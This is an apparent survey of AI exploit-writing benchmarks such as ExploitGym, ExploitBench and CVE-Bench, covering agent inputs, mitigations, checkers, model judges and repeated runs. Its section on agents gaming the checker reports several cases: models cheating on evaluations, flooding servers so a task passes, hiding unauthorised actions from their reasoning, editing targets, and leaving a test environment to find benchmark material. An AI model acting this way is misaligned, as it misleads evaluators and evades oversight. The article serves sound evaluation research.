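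A triggering input would have saved GPT-5.5 this step, but it probably wouldn't have led to many more exploits, because most of the model's difficulties came after the stage where such an input helps. The model gained capabilities inside V8's sandbox on 13 of the 41 vulnerabilities, got beyond the sandbox on two and ran its own code on none.

ExploitGym lets a tester supply or withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch separately, so running it with different combinations would show how much each one helps the agent. However, Wang and colleagues published results only for the default combination. Comparing ExploitGym's scores with ExploitBench's cannot isolate the effect of each kind of help, because the two tests also differ in their vulnerabilities, limits and checkers.

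Agents in the same test may receive different instructions. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file that the other models did not, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that instructions tailored to a model could raise its score. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same prompt, telling it that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must work only from what its tools return. As with the similar instruction in the competition-puzzle experiments, nobody can be sure that a model obeys this one.

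### Information about everything except the flaw

An agent may know all about a flaw and still be unable to reach it without a login. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three agent programs on 80 published web vulnerabilities. The agents' performance fell by more than a third when they received incomplete login information. The models are old by now, but test designers still have to choose whether to supply a working account. Supplying one simulates an attack by a customer, an employee or someone with a stolen password, while withholding it simulates an attack by an outsider.

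Wan (2026), in *VAST*, studied the effect of explaining how an application works. VAST builds practice targets from records of known vulnerabilities and puts extra steps in front of the flaw, such as opening a session and preparing a draft in the right order. Three recent models made 90 attempts under each of three conditions:

| What the models learned about the application | Attempts solved |
|---|---|
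| A catalogue of its routes and parameters | 12 of 90 |
| The catalogue and a general hint | 14 of 90 |
| An explanation of the whole workflow | 76 of 90 |

The vulnerabilities were the same each time, so nearly all the difference came from knowing how to reach them. In a smaller experiment on a service that passes jobs to background programs, giving the agent a list of the installed modules raised the number of successes from none of 18 to all 18. These effects may be larger than on real software, because Wan designed the extra steps and real products don't necessarily have them. The results still show that an agent can easily score low because it doesn't know the application, rather than because it can't write the exploit. A test report should therefore list everything the agent received, including accounts, documentation and source code, and say whether it could search the web.

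### Why an exploit can depend on one build

A build is a program compiled from a particular version of its source code with particular options. Two builds can contain the same flaw but need different exploits.

An exploit for a memory error often fails on a different version of the program because the memory layout has changed. The exploit may depend on how far one object lies from another, or on the distance between a leaked address and the function it wants to call. Adding a field to a data structure can change those distances. An overflow that used to overwrite something useful may then overwrite something harmless or crash the program.

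Compiler options also matter. The same source code can produce a program with or without stack canaries, and a debugging version may stop with an error where the normal version carries on. Google's fuzzing service compiles programs with sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program at the first memory violation. This helps find bugs but makes further exploitation impossible, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every userspace program in ExploitGym without sanitizers.

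Configuration determines whether an attacker can reach the flaw at all, as with the Cisco gateway and its file reputation service. Differences in a program's dependencies, the other software it relies on, can also break an exploit. A different memory allocator may arrange objects differently, and a web application that uses a different database may need a differently written request. The problem is worse in the Linux kernel. According to Wang and colleagues, a change of version or configuration can alter the kernel's behaviour so much that the attacker needs a strategy tailored to the build.

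Google's bounty programme for V8 rewards this extra work. It pays $10,000 for the first working exploit for each combination of a flaw and a deployed version of V8, so a researcher can be paid for exploiting a known flaw in a new version, even if the flaw is already public.

Testers have to stop the target from changing by accident. Lee and Brumley pinned the version of everything they could identify in ExploitBench: the operating system image, its packages, and V8's source code, build tools and other dependencies. Anyone who rebuilds the environment later should get the same software. Each vulnerability comes with five builds of the vulnerable version and four of the patched one. The agent can modify and recompile its own copy, but the grader runs the agent's exploit only against the original builds. By contrast, Lee and Brumley report that ExploitGym's containers install current packages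 when someone builds them, so two laboratories that build the same task months apart might get slightly different targets.

Fixing the build makes a result repeatable but provides little evidence about the next version. ExploitBench's grader runs each exploit three times on the same build, with memory arranged differently each time, so the exploit has to tolerate changes in memory layout but not in version. Lee and Brumley say they do not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure of the version, and they warn against reading their scores as success rates against deployed software.

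### Moving an exploit to another version

*CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well exploits carry over from one software version to another. The researchers built working exploits for 97 published vulnerabilities in Python web software, then examined older releases that four major vulnerability databases do not list as affected, going back up to five releases for each vulnerability. They confirmed that 149 of the 297 releases were vulnerable. The original exploit worked unchanged on only 22 of these (15%), and the other 127 needed a modified exploit.

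The changes were of several kinds, and some exploits needed more than one:

| Change needed | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Using a function or module that had a different name or place | 58 |
| Adjusting the input | 41 |
| Reaching the flaw by a different route | 29 |
| Repairing the software environment | 22 |
| Changing the configuration | 17 |

The 15% is not an estimate for software in general. Exploits for Python web applications usually don't depend on memory addresses, so exploits for memory errors may carry over even less often. But these releases all lie outside the listed range, and an exploit would probably work more often on versions inside it, which tend to be more similar to the one it was written for.

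Distance between versions also seems to affect whether an exploit can be adapted. In a pilot study of ten vulnerabilities, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tried to adapt exploits by hand to every available earlier release. They succeeded on about 62% of the releases one step back and 6% of those ten steps back. Much of the decline occurred because many of the older releases did not appear to contain the flaw, not because the exploits were harder to adapt.

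A version can be vulnerable even if an exploit fails on it. One of the vulnerabilities lets an attacker slow down Django, a popular web framework, by submitting text that takes a very long time to process. The databases list versions from 4.2 onwards as affected. Nobody had assessed version 4.0, because Django's developers had already stopped supporting it. The published exploit finished in 0.006 seconds on 4.0, but a different input made the same function take more than seven seconds. The slowdown disappeared when Nguyen-Huu and colleagues applied the official fix.

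AI agents can do some of this adaptation. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues gave 18 combinations of model and agent program the original exploit, the advisory, the patch and the older release's source code. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source program OpenHands, produced a valid exploit for 74 of the 127 releases (58.3%). A tool adapted from earlier research, which could change only the exploit's input, succeeded on 11. The 29 tasks that needed a different route to the flaw were the hardest, and no combination solved more than 11 of them.

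If the best agent had also rerun the original exploit wherever that was enough, it would have covered 96 of the 149 vulnerable releases, or 64%. This figure is more relevant than the 15% to whether an attacker could move an exploit to a neighbouring version. Newer models would probably do better, but the benchmark contains only releases that a person managed to exploit within an hour. The hardest cases are probably missing, because on another 53 releases the vulnerable code seemed reachable but neither researcher succeeded in time.

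The same study gives a rough idea of how much it helps to start from a working exploit. When the researchers withheld the original exploit and the specification of its environment from one combination, its success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. The agent presumably still had the advisory, the patch and the source code. Because the researchers removed the exploit and the specification together, some of the drop may come from the agent having to reconstruct the right environment.

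Research on moving exploits between versions predates the work with language models and Python. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe VulScope, which covers 470 vulnerability-version pairs in C and C++ programs, and Diffploit, which covers 689 tasks in 79 Java libraries. Both projects judge success by crashes or fixed software tests, so their results can't simply be pooled with those for web applications. A designer of a new exploit test could still borrow the basic method, which is to run each successful exploit unchanged on several neighbouring builds, then let the agent revise it, and report the two success rates separately.

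### When the target does not have the real flaw

A product can use a vulnerable version of a component without being vulnerable itself. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) examined 75 cases in which a popular open-source project used a component with a known vulnerability. Human reviewers judged that the vulnerability affected the project in 22 cases (29%). In 38 others, the project had no reachable path to the vulnerable code. In the remaining 15, the project was unaffected because of its configuration or environment, or because the vulnerable code was absent.

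The reviewers based these judgements on code analysis, so they may have missed an unusual way of reaching a flaw. Well-maintained projects may also not be typical. Still, the results show why an exploit against a component running alone in a container can overstate the danger to products that include it. ExploitGym's userspace tasks raise this concern because, as Lee and Brumley note, the targets are fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass input straight to the code under test. In a finished product, other code may check or change the input first.

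A test target can also be an imitation that lacks the original flaw. Wan found this problem in VAST after the first experiments. Each of VAST's scenarios had to pass four checks: ordinary use works, the reference exploit works, an attempt that should fail does fail, and the exploit stops working when the tester switches on the patch. A service can pass all four without containing the flaw it is supposed to reproduce. For example, a designer could write a service that reveals a secret in response to one odd request, and a "patched" mode that refuses the request. The service would pass even if the original flaw worked by a different mechanism.

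Wan inspected the code of 12 of the 88 scenarios by hand. He withdrew seven because they differed too much from the flaws they were meant to represent. One was supposed to involve unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from data supplied by an attacker, but its code did not deserialise anything. Others lacked the login protocol, shell commands or file access on which the original flaws depended. He kept the remaining five only as simplified models with narrower descriptions.

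So none of the 12 scenarios kept its original claim unchanged. These 12 were later additions to the benchmark, not a random sample, so the other 76 may be much better. But those 76 received only an automated scan for the expected libraries and a working patch switch. That scan can't establish that the flaw behaves as it does in the real product.

The safest approach is to run the original vulnerable software and confirm that a known exploit works on it and fails after the official fix. Liu and colleagues built and tested their 80 environments by hand and prepared a working exploit for each. In complicated environments, agents often ran exploit code without triggering the vulnerability, and the known exploits let the researchers tell whether the agent or the environment was at fault.

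### Results with mitigations on

The ExploitGym scores of May 2026 come from targets with their main defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned on standard mitigations and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Userspace programs, V8 and the kernel all had randomised memory addresses in these reruns. The userspace programs also had stack canaries, V8 had its own sandbox, and the kernel had a restriction on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary programs access to more kernel code and therefore to more flaws.

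The table shows the number of successes before and after.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| The four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With the defences in place, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. Some agents got around the defences by guessing the few bits of an address that they needed, and others used published techniques for escaping V8's sandbox. The most effective defences sometimes differed between the two models. Mythos Preview kept nearly half of its V8 exploits, whereas GPT-5.5 kept only three of 27 but did better on the kernel.

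Wang and colleagues write that, with mitigations on, agents still succeeded on 37 userspace tasks, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks. These totals appear to add up each model's successes, so a task that two models solved would count twice. For userspace, the models' successes of 25, 10 and 2 add up to 37. The number of different tasks solved could be anywhere from 50, if the models' successes overlapped as much as possible, to 69, if none overlapped.

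Rerunning only the solved tasks creates two further problems. An agent with an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 50 on the first attempt. If the tester reruns those 50 unchanged, the agent will solve about 25, and a reader might think that some new defence had halved its success. The agent could also have solved about 25 of the tasks it failed the first time, but the tester doesn't rerun those.

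Both effects could be present in ExploitGym, where each model made one attempt per task. The fall from 157 to 45 may therefore exaggerate how much the mitigations reduced Mythos Preview's success, and 45 of 898, or 5%, may understate its success rate on the whole benchmark with mitigations on. Some variation between attempts is likely, since in ExploitBench Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 vulnerabilities but typically succeeded in only two of three runs on each.

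Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, especially for GPT-5.4, which went from 54 successes to three. To measure the effect properly, a tester would run all the tasks several times with the defences on and several times with them off. Switching on one defence at a time would also show which ones caused the drop. The published results only compare having all the defences on with having none. They are also from May, and GPT-6 Astra's much higher ExploitGym score suggests that current models would probably get past the defences more often.

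ExploitBench, by contrast, keeps V8's production defences on throughout. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of its 41 vulnerabilities (44%), compared with 17 of 185 in ExploitGym's V8 set with defences on (9%). This roughly fivefold difference can't be attributed solely to having the patch rather than a triggering input, because the two tests also use different vulnerabilities and allow different numbers of attempts. In ExploitBench the model had three runs of up to 300 turns on each vulnerability. In ExploitGym it got a second run, with defences on, only if it had succeeded without them.

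In both tests, the agent attacks V8 through d8, a small program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser. In Chrome, V8 runs inside a renderer, the process that displays a web page, and a separate sandbox limits what that process can do to the computer. An attacker who takes control of V8 in Chrome would normally still have to escape from the renderer, often with a second vulnerability. ExploitBench's 18 successes exploit a well-defended engine but fall short of taking over a computer through Chrome.

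## Deciding what counts as a working exploit

ExploitBench and ExploitGym also use different checkers, so an agent has to do different things to succeed in each. A checker can accept an attempt that exploited nothing, or reject one that worked. The table compares five kinds of checker, ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence of a working exploit.

| Checker | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
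|---|---|---|
| A model compares the exploit's text with a reference exploit | Plausible code that fails when someone runs it | A working exploit that takes a different route |
| The program crashes | A fake crash, or one with an unrelated cause | A flaw that does damage without a crash |
| The vulnerable build behaves differently from the fixed one | An input that triggers the flaw but leads no further | A flaw with no visible symptom |
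| The agent captures a flag | A flag taken through another flaw | Partial progress, such as the ability to read protected memory |
| The agent demonstrates a primitive or runs its own code | Use of another flaw, unless the checker tests for this | An unreliable exploit, or one that ends in an unexpected way |

The order reflects how much control over the target a pass establishes, not how well each checker identifies the flaw the agent used. A comparison with the fixed build can be better evidence of which flaw the agent used than a captured flag.

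### Judging the text, a crash or a difference between builds

The weakest approach is to score an exploit without running it. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write exploits from published information about each vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each answer out of 26 by comparing it with an exploit for the same flaw from ExploitDB, a public collection.

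Seven of the 26 points are for avoiding damage, guarding against unintended use and documenting the code. A script that does nothing could earn most of these. On 46 flaws that allow remote code execution, GPT-4o averaged 7.1 points, 2.2 of which came from these three criteria. A working exploit would lose points for safety if it were destructive, and might lose points if it attacked the flaw in a different way from the reference.

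OpenAI's o3 came first with 17.0 points, or 65% of the maximum. The points rate the exploits' text, so they don't show how many of the exploits work, or whether any do. GPT-5.2 came second with 16.1 and was also the judge, so a preference for its own style may have helped it. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping execution as the main test and using model judges for secondary qualities, such as how realistic or portable an exploit is. Scoring the text may be the only option for a closed product that the tester can't run, but it leaves the exploit untested.

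A crash shows that the input affected the program, but the program may have run out of memory or hit a different flaw. An agent can also fake a crash. In early versions of ExploitBench, a script could exit with the code that normally signals a memory error, until Lee and Brumley blocked this.

Running the same input on a build that contains the fix removes many of these errors, since an unrelated crash should normally happen on both builds. In CyberGym, according to Chen and colleagues, an input passes if it makes a sanitizer report a memory error before the fix but not after it. The comparison can still mislead if the fixed version contains other changes.

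Both methods also miss flaws with no visible symptom, such as many in V8's just-in-time compiler, so an agent may trigger one and get no credit. Attackers usually want the program to keep running, so on a normal build a polished exploit may be less likely to crash the target than a clumsy one.

### ExploitBench's 16 capabilities

Lee and Brumley sort ExploitBench's 16 capabilities into five tiers, from Tier 5, the easiest, to Tier 1, control of the program.

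| Tier | Capabilities | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Running the patched function; running the patched lines | It records which code the input reaches |
| 4 | Behaving differently on the two builds; causing a memory-error report; crashing only the vulnerable build | It runs the input on the vulnerable and the fixed build |
| 3 | Finding an object's address; forging an object; reading and writing memory inside V8's sandbox | It sets random challenges that only a working primitive can answer |
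| 2 | Leaking the addresses of the program, its standard library and its stack; reading and writing memory anywhere in the process | It sets random challenges outside the sandbox |
| 1 | Redirecting the program to a given address; running the attacker's own code | It picks a random address, then a random label that ordinary JavaScript has no means of setting |

For example, to test whether an agent can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader stores a new random number there and gives the exploit the number's address. The exploit has to return the number. A number copied from an earlier run won't match, and printing the right number on the screen doesn't count because the grader collects results through a separate channel.

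The grader runs three rounds, each with different challenges and a different memory layout. The agent gets credit for a capability only if it passes all three.

This rule excluded many AI-written exploits that did not work. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which the agent had either leaked earlier or guessed. None received credit, because the right address changed between rounds. Some were probably intermediate attempts. Still, someone who only read the code might have mistaken the submissions for working exploits, as might a checker that ran each one once with a fixed memory layout.

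An exploit that works half the time would usually fail a test that requires three passes out of three, although it might still be useful to an attacker who can try again. Lee and Brumley accept this undercount because they want to measure reliable exploits.

The grading is generous in that an agent may submit as many attempts as it likes and keeps every capability it earns. It could demonstrate reading in one script and writing in another without ever combining them. The middle tiers therefore show which capabilities an agent achieved at some point, and only the top tier requires it to combine enough of them to take control.

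### One set of runs, several headlines

The table gives Lee and Brumley's results from May 2026 for four of their nine models. It counts a flaw if the model succeeded on it in at least one of three runs.

| Number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model... | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reached the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
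| built a primitive inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| built a primitive beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's score depends on which tier counts as success. GPT-5.5 triggered two-thirds of known V8 flaws but fully exploited none of them. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the tier. Mythos Preview triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws but got beyond the sandbox on more than ten times as many. The ranking can change too. GPT-5.5 triggered more flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini built primitives inside the sandbox for more flaws.

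In the main setting, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code through about half of the flaws it had triggered, while GPT-5.5 did so with none. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, it succeeded with one flaw. A test that stopped at the crash would have missed most of this difference between the models.

Other summaries of the benchmark give different figures. On 18 May, the public leaderboard that Lee and Brumley maintain showed Mythos Preview reaching Tier 1 on 21 flaws (51%), compared with 18 (44%) in their paper. The leaderboard may have included runs that the paper left out, since the paper uses only three of the five runs they collected per flaw for Anthropic's models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. Mythos Preview's average on the leaderboard was between 9.5 and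 10 capabilities, or about 60%.

Depending on what counts as a working exploit, the same model could reasonably be reported as scoring 90%, 60%, 51% or 44% on the same benchmark. It is therefore unclear how many flaws GPT-5.6 Sol fully exploited to score 78.5%, but GPT-6 Astra's 100% implies code execution on every flaw, however OpenAI counted.

Defenders can use the tiers to help decide which flaw to patch first. A bug that an agent can turn into a crash is less urgent than one it can use, with the same effort, to escape the sandbox. A single pass/fail test at either the top or the bottom tier would hide this difference.

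### Why ExploitGym requires more than a flag

In ExploitGym's userspace and V8 tasks, a small helper program with root privileges can read the flag, and the agent has to make the target run that program. The kernel tasks put the flag on a storage device that the agent can't open without escaping its restrictions. A correct flag is therefore good evidence that the agent gained access it wasn't supposed to have, but it doesn't show how the agent did so.

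Success also required the agent to use the flaw it was given, which ruled out many captured flags. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results with mitigations off.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
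| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes. Ninety of GPT-5.5's flags didn't count as successes, so using its flag total as the number of known vulnerabilities it exploited would overstate that number by three-quarters.

Wang and colleagues read the traces of such runs and found that, most often, the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for others, occasionally by fuzzing it. These agents still broke into the target, and their use of other flaws may be a sign of skill at finding variants.

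Whether to count an exploit that uses a flaw other than the intended one depends on the question being asked. If a company wants to know whether an agent could break into an old version of its software, an exploit for any flaw counts. If it wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, an exploit for a different flaw is of very little use. Wang and colleagues chose the second question because it suits defenders who have to assess a specific vulnerability. This choice also makes models easier to compare, since old software often contains several flaws, some much easier to exploit than others.

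### How well the model judges agree with people

The AI judge receives the agent's trace, the exploit files, the original triggering input and the description of the flaw. Wang and colleagues gave the same instructions to two judges, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

To test the judges, two researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag and then settled their disagreements. Both were unsure about one run, which they dropped. Of the other 58, they decided that 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge's labels matched theirs on all 58 runs, and the Claude judge's matched on 56. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it had accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw.

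In the benchmark itself, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 captured flags (94%), and people decided the other 19. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because two models can make the same mistake. Combined with the expert check, it suggests the judges are accurate enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart.

The 313 flags exclude all runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out. Only the Claude judge assessed those runs, which account for 262 of the 575 flags in the table. The top score in ExploitGym therefore depends on a single judge, which comes from the same company as the model and made both of the known errors.

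The effect is probably small. The Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 unrelated exploits (7%). It rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's flags, so if it missed unrelated exploits at the same rate there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count. With only 28 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. That would remove about 21 successes and leave Mythos Preview with 136, still ahead of GPT-5.5. A second judge, or a human check of a sample of Mythos Preview's runs, would be better evidence than this estimate.

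### The dispute over flags and judges

Lee and Brumley have two objections to ExploitGym's method. The first is that a flag doesn't show how much the agent had to do. The agent gets the same flag whether it reaches the helper program by using a feature meant only for debugging, by relying on the sandbox being off, or by defeating every defence in V8. They estimate that ExploitGym's default setting, with V8's defences off, corresponds roughly to their Tier 3.

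They also concede that a flag works for any kind of target and is better for measuring how many flaws allow some form of code execution. Their own check for code execution would need redesigning for another browser engine. It also rejects an exploit whose last step is to start a program already on the machine, even though an attacker could do a lot of harm that way.

Lee and Brumley also object to the model judge, which may be biased and may give different verdicts on the same run. ExploitBench's grader always gives the same result for the same submission and the same random values. They care about consistency partly because AI developers use such tests to train models, and inconsistent rewards make training less efficient.

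Their paper says that a model judge measures ExploitGym's outcome, but it leaves out the flag. The judge can only take successes away, so Mythos Preview could not have scored above the 226 flags it captured, however lenient the judge was. This makes ExploitGym's judge much safer than the one in Chen and colleagues' study, where the whole score was a model's opinion of some text.

Lee and Brumley say that ExploitBench needs no separate check for the intended flaw because its tests are designed to align with that flaw. This is true of the comparison between the vulnerable and fixed builds, but less clear for the higher tiers. As they describe the grader, the part that checks primitives and code execution runs the exploit only on the vulnerable build, and the random challenges test what the exploit can do, not which flaw it uses. A version of V8 from 2024 may well contain other flaws that Google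 fixed later. They report that, as far as they could confirm, the models produced no new zero-days, but an exploit for one of those later-fixed flaws would not count as one.

Agents in ExploitBench are given the patch, so the intended flaw is the obvious place to start. Agents in ExploitGym also had a strong hint, a triggering input, but Mythos Preview still captured 31% of its flags without using the intended flaw. A few of its 18 successes in ExploitBench could therefore have used another flaw too, but the published results don't show how many did, if any.

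A tester could combine the two benchmarks' methods by first running every successful exploit again on a build that differs only in the official fix. If the exploit still works, it must be using something other than the intended flaw. If it fails, it probably used that flaw, although the fix might also have moved something in memory that the exploit relied on. A model judge or a person could then read the traces of the doubtful cases.

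### Scoring errors in CVE-Bench

Automatic checkers that don't use a model can also be wrong, and CVE-Bench is the best-documented case. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether an agent can complete the task only if it has the skill being tested, and whether the checker reports success only if the agent has completed the task. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that seven had faults of the first kind and seven had faults of the second. In a customer-service test, an agent that returned empty answers scored 38%.

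CVE-Bench's developers then used the checklist on their own benchmark, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes the errors they found. Some tasks require the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The old checker looked only at whether anyone had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly, without attacking the application. The developers became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at one of the more complicated tasks. They changed the server to accept connections only from the application, which affected three tasks.

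Another nine tasks involve extracting data by making a database pause. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command could appear in a part of the query that the database never ran. Agents now have to retrieve specific data. In two other tasks, the checker counted a failed login as a success, and in another, anyone could open the administrator's page without a password.

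The developers say that success rates fell by up to 10% after the first change and up to 32.5% after the second. The checklist paper's claim that the corrections reduced overestimation by 33% "in absolute terms" is apparently the 32.5% figure, rounded. It can't mean 33 percentage points across the whole benchmark, because the nine affected tasks are only 22.5% of the 40, but it may apply to those nine alone. Scores from the old and corrected versions are not comparable, though this doesn't mean that every published CVE-Bench score was 33 points too high.

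### Agents that game the checker

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a related problem in its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. In one task, the agent was supposed to send a crafted request that would put the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the checker counted this as a success because the server was down. CAISI found that several models had used such shortcuts, often on the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem lay as much in the tasks as in the models.

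Hamin and Edelman's November 2025 summary, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reports that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs succeeded by cheating. That figure is a share of all runs, including failures, so the share of successful runs that cheated must be higher. Hamin and Edelman call it a lower bound because their method, an AI search of the logs followed by human review, may have missed some cases.

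Crashing a server by flooding it is no evidence that the agent can exploit the CVE, because an attacker can try flooding on many servers without knowing of any flaw. Flooding is still a real attack, and the server's owner may not care how the crash happened.

Newer models still look for shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute saw models consider whether an action would break the rules and then take it anyway. In 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised actions, so a reviewer reading only the reasoning would miss many of them. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which were running ExploitGym, left their test environment to look for benchmark material.

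### What a human reviewer should check

Reviewers can't examine every run in a large benchmark, but they can check a random sample of successes and any surprising ones, such as a weak model solving a hard task. Sampling failures is also useful, because a faulty checker may have rejected exploits that worked.

The reviewer should first establish that the exploit used the intended flaw by tracing the agent's commands and the program's behaviour, rather than relying on the agent's explanation alone. Rerunning the exploit on the fixed build provides supporting evidence.

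The exploit also has to work on a clean target that the agent has never touched. CAISI saw agents edit their local copy of the vulnerable program to make it easier to attack. This never helped them, because the real target was on another machine, but a checker that used the edited copy could have counted the exploit as working. Files left over from earlier attempts can cause similar trouble. Zhu and colleagues mention a programming benchmark that left the correct answers in the graphics card's memory, where agents could read them.

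Repeatability is partly a matter of degree, so the reviewer should run the exploit several times from a fresh start and report how often it works and what happens when it fails. An exploit that works one time in ten may be useful against a service that restarts by itself, but nearly useless against one that stays down and alerts its owner.

The exploit should be tested on a configuration that people actually use, with a normal release build, its usual defences on, and only the access an attacker would usually have. Testers should report anything they switched off to make the task possible. Reviewers should also be careful about calling an attack unrealistic. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview succeeded with an approach that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

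Finally, the reviewer should ask what the attacker gained. Running a command is no gain for someone who already had permission to run it. Reading another user's data may be serious even if the agent never ran any code, but ExploitGym would record it as a failure. A success in ExploitBench proves control of V8, but the exploit only has to leave a harmless mark. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploit could carry a useful payload, avoid security software or keep its access afterwards, and an attacker would often need all three.

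## Repeating runs and setting budgets

To measure how reliably an agent can write exploits, testers have to restart it from the beginning for each attempt. Rerunning a finished exploit only shows how reliable that exploit is. An agent might fail 19 times and then produce an exploit that works on every target with the same build. The headline score therefore depends on how many times testers restart the agent and how they combine the results.

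### Three success rates

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of exploiting a particular flaw in each run, and the runs are independent. Three different success rates follow.

| Measure | Formula | With p = 30% and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success per run | p | 30% |
| Success in at least one of k runs | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 66% |
| Success in all k runs | p^k | 2.7% |

With ten runs, the chance of at least one success rises to 97%, even though the agent is no better. Some benchmarks in He and colleagues' survey report single runs, while others report the best of three, five or ten, so readers can't compare their percentages directly.

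The formulas apply to one flaw at a time. An agent that always exploits 30% of the flaws in a benchmark and never exploits the rest would score 30% on all three measures. Real agents fall between that case and one where every flaw is equally hard. According to Lee and Brumley, Claude Mythos Preview got beyond V8's sandbox in 41 of its 123 ExploitBench runs (33%), which covered 41 flaws with three runs each. If all the flaws had been equally hard for it, it should have done so at least once on about 70% of them. It did so on 21 (51%), because its successes were concentrated on some flaws. It can't have succeeded in all three runs on more than ten flaws (24%), since eleven such flaws, plus at least one success on each of the other ten, would add up to at least 43 successful runs.

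Lee and Brumley also report that, on flaws where at least one run built a primitive inside the sandbox, about 60–80% of a model's runs did. This figure and Mythos Preview's typical two code executions in three runs both overstate reliability somewhat, because they leave out the flaws on which every run failed. With three runs per flaw, an agent with a 30% chance of success on every flaw would appear to succeed in 46% of runs if the tester counted only flaws with at least one success.

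### Which rate matters to whom

An attacker with a private copy of the target can run the agent repeatedly, check each result and use only an exploit that works. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of at least one success in as many runs as their budget allows. The attacker can also switch models. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview alone, and had only 91 successes in common.

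The success rate per run is more relevant to an attacker who has to run the agent directly on a live system and gets only one try. Benchmarks usually don't count the drawbacks of retrying on such a system. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out that repeated runs take more time and resources and may trigger detection if the test is supposed to be covert. An attacker who gets one try at the target but can prepare in private can discard the agent's failures beforehand, so what matters is how reliably the finished exploit works on the real target.

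A defender testing a patch needs only one successful exploit to know that the patch has failed, so the best-of-k figure is the right one here too. Failures are harder to interpret. If an agent exploits the unpatched program in 30% of runs, it will fail three times in a row 34% of the time even if the patch does nothing, and only after nine failures does that chance drop below 5%. The defender therefore has to run the agent on the unpatched version too. Even nine failures might not be enough if the patch blocks the easiest route and leaves a harder one open.

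Success in all k runs matters to a company that plans to run an agent once on each new release and rely on the result. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that Claude Code succeeded in all three attempts on about 75% of the tasks, while CHECKMATE, which combines a language model with a conventional planning program, did so on 100%. CHECKMATE's costs also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 13% of the mean, compared with 45% for Claude Code. The harness can therefore affect an agent's consistency as well as its best result.

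### What 18 out of 41 can show

Mythos Preview's 18 successes on 41 flaws make 44%, but another set of 41 V8 flaws would probably have given a different figure. A confidence interval shows roughly how different. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. For a proportion p out of n cases, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

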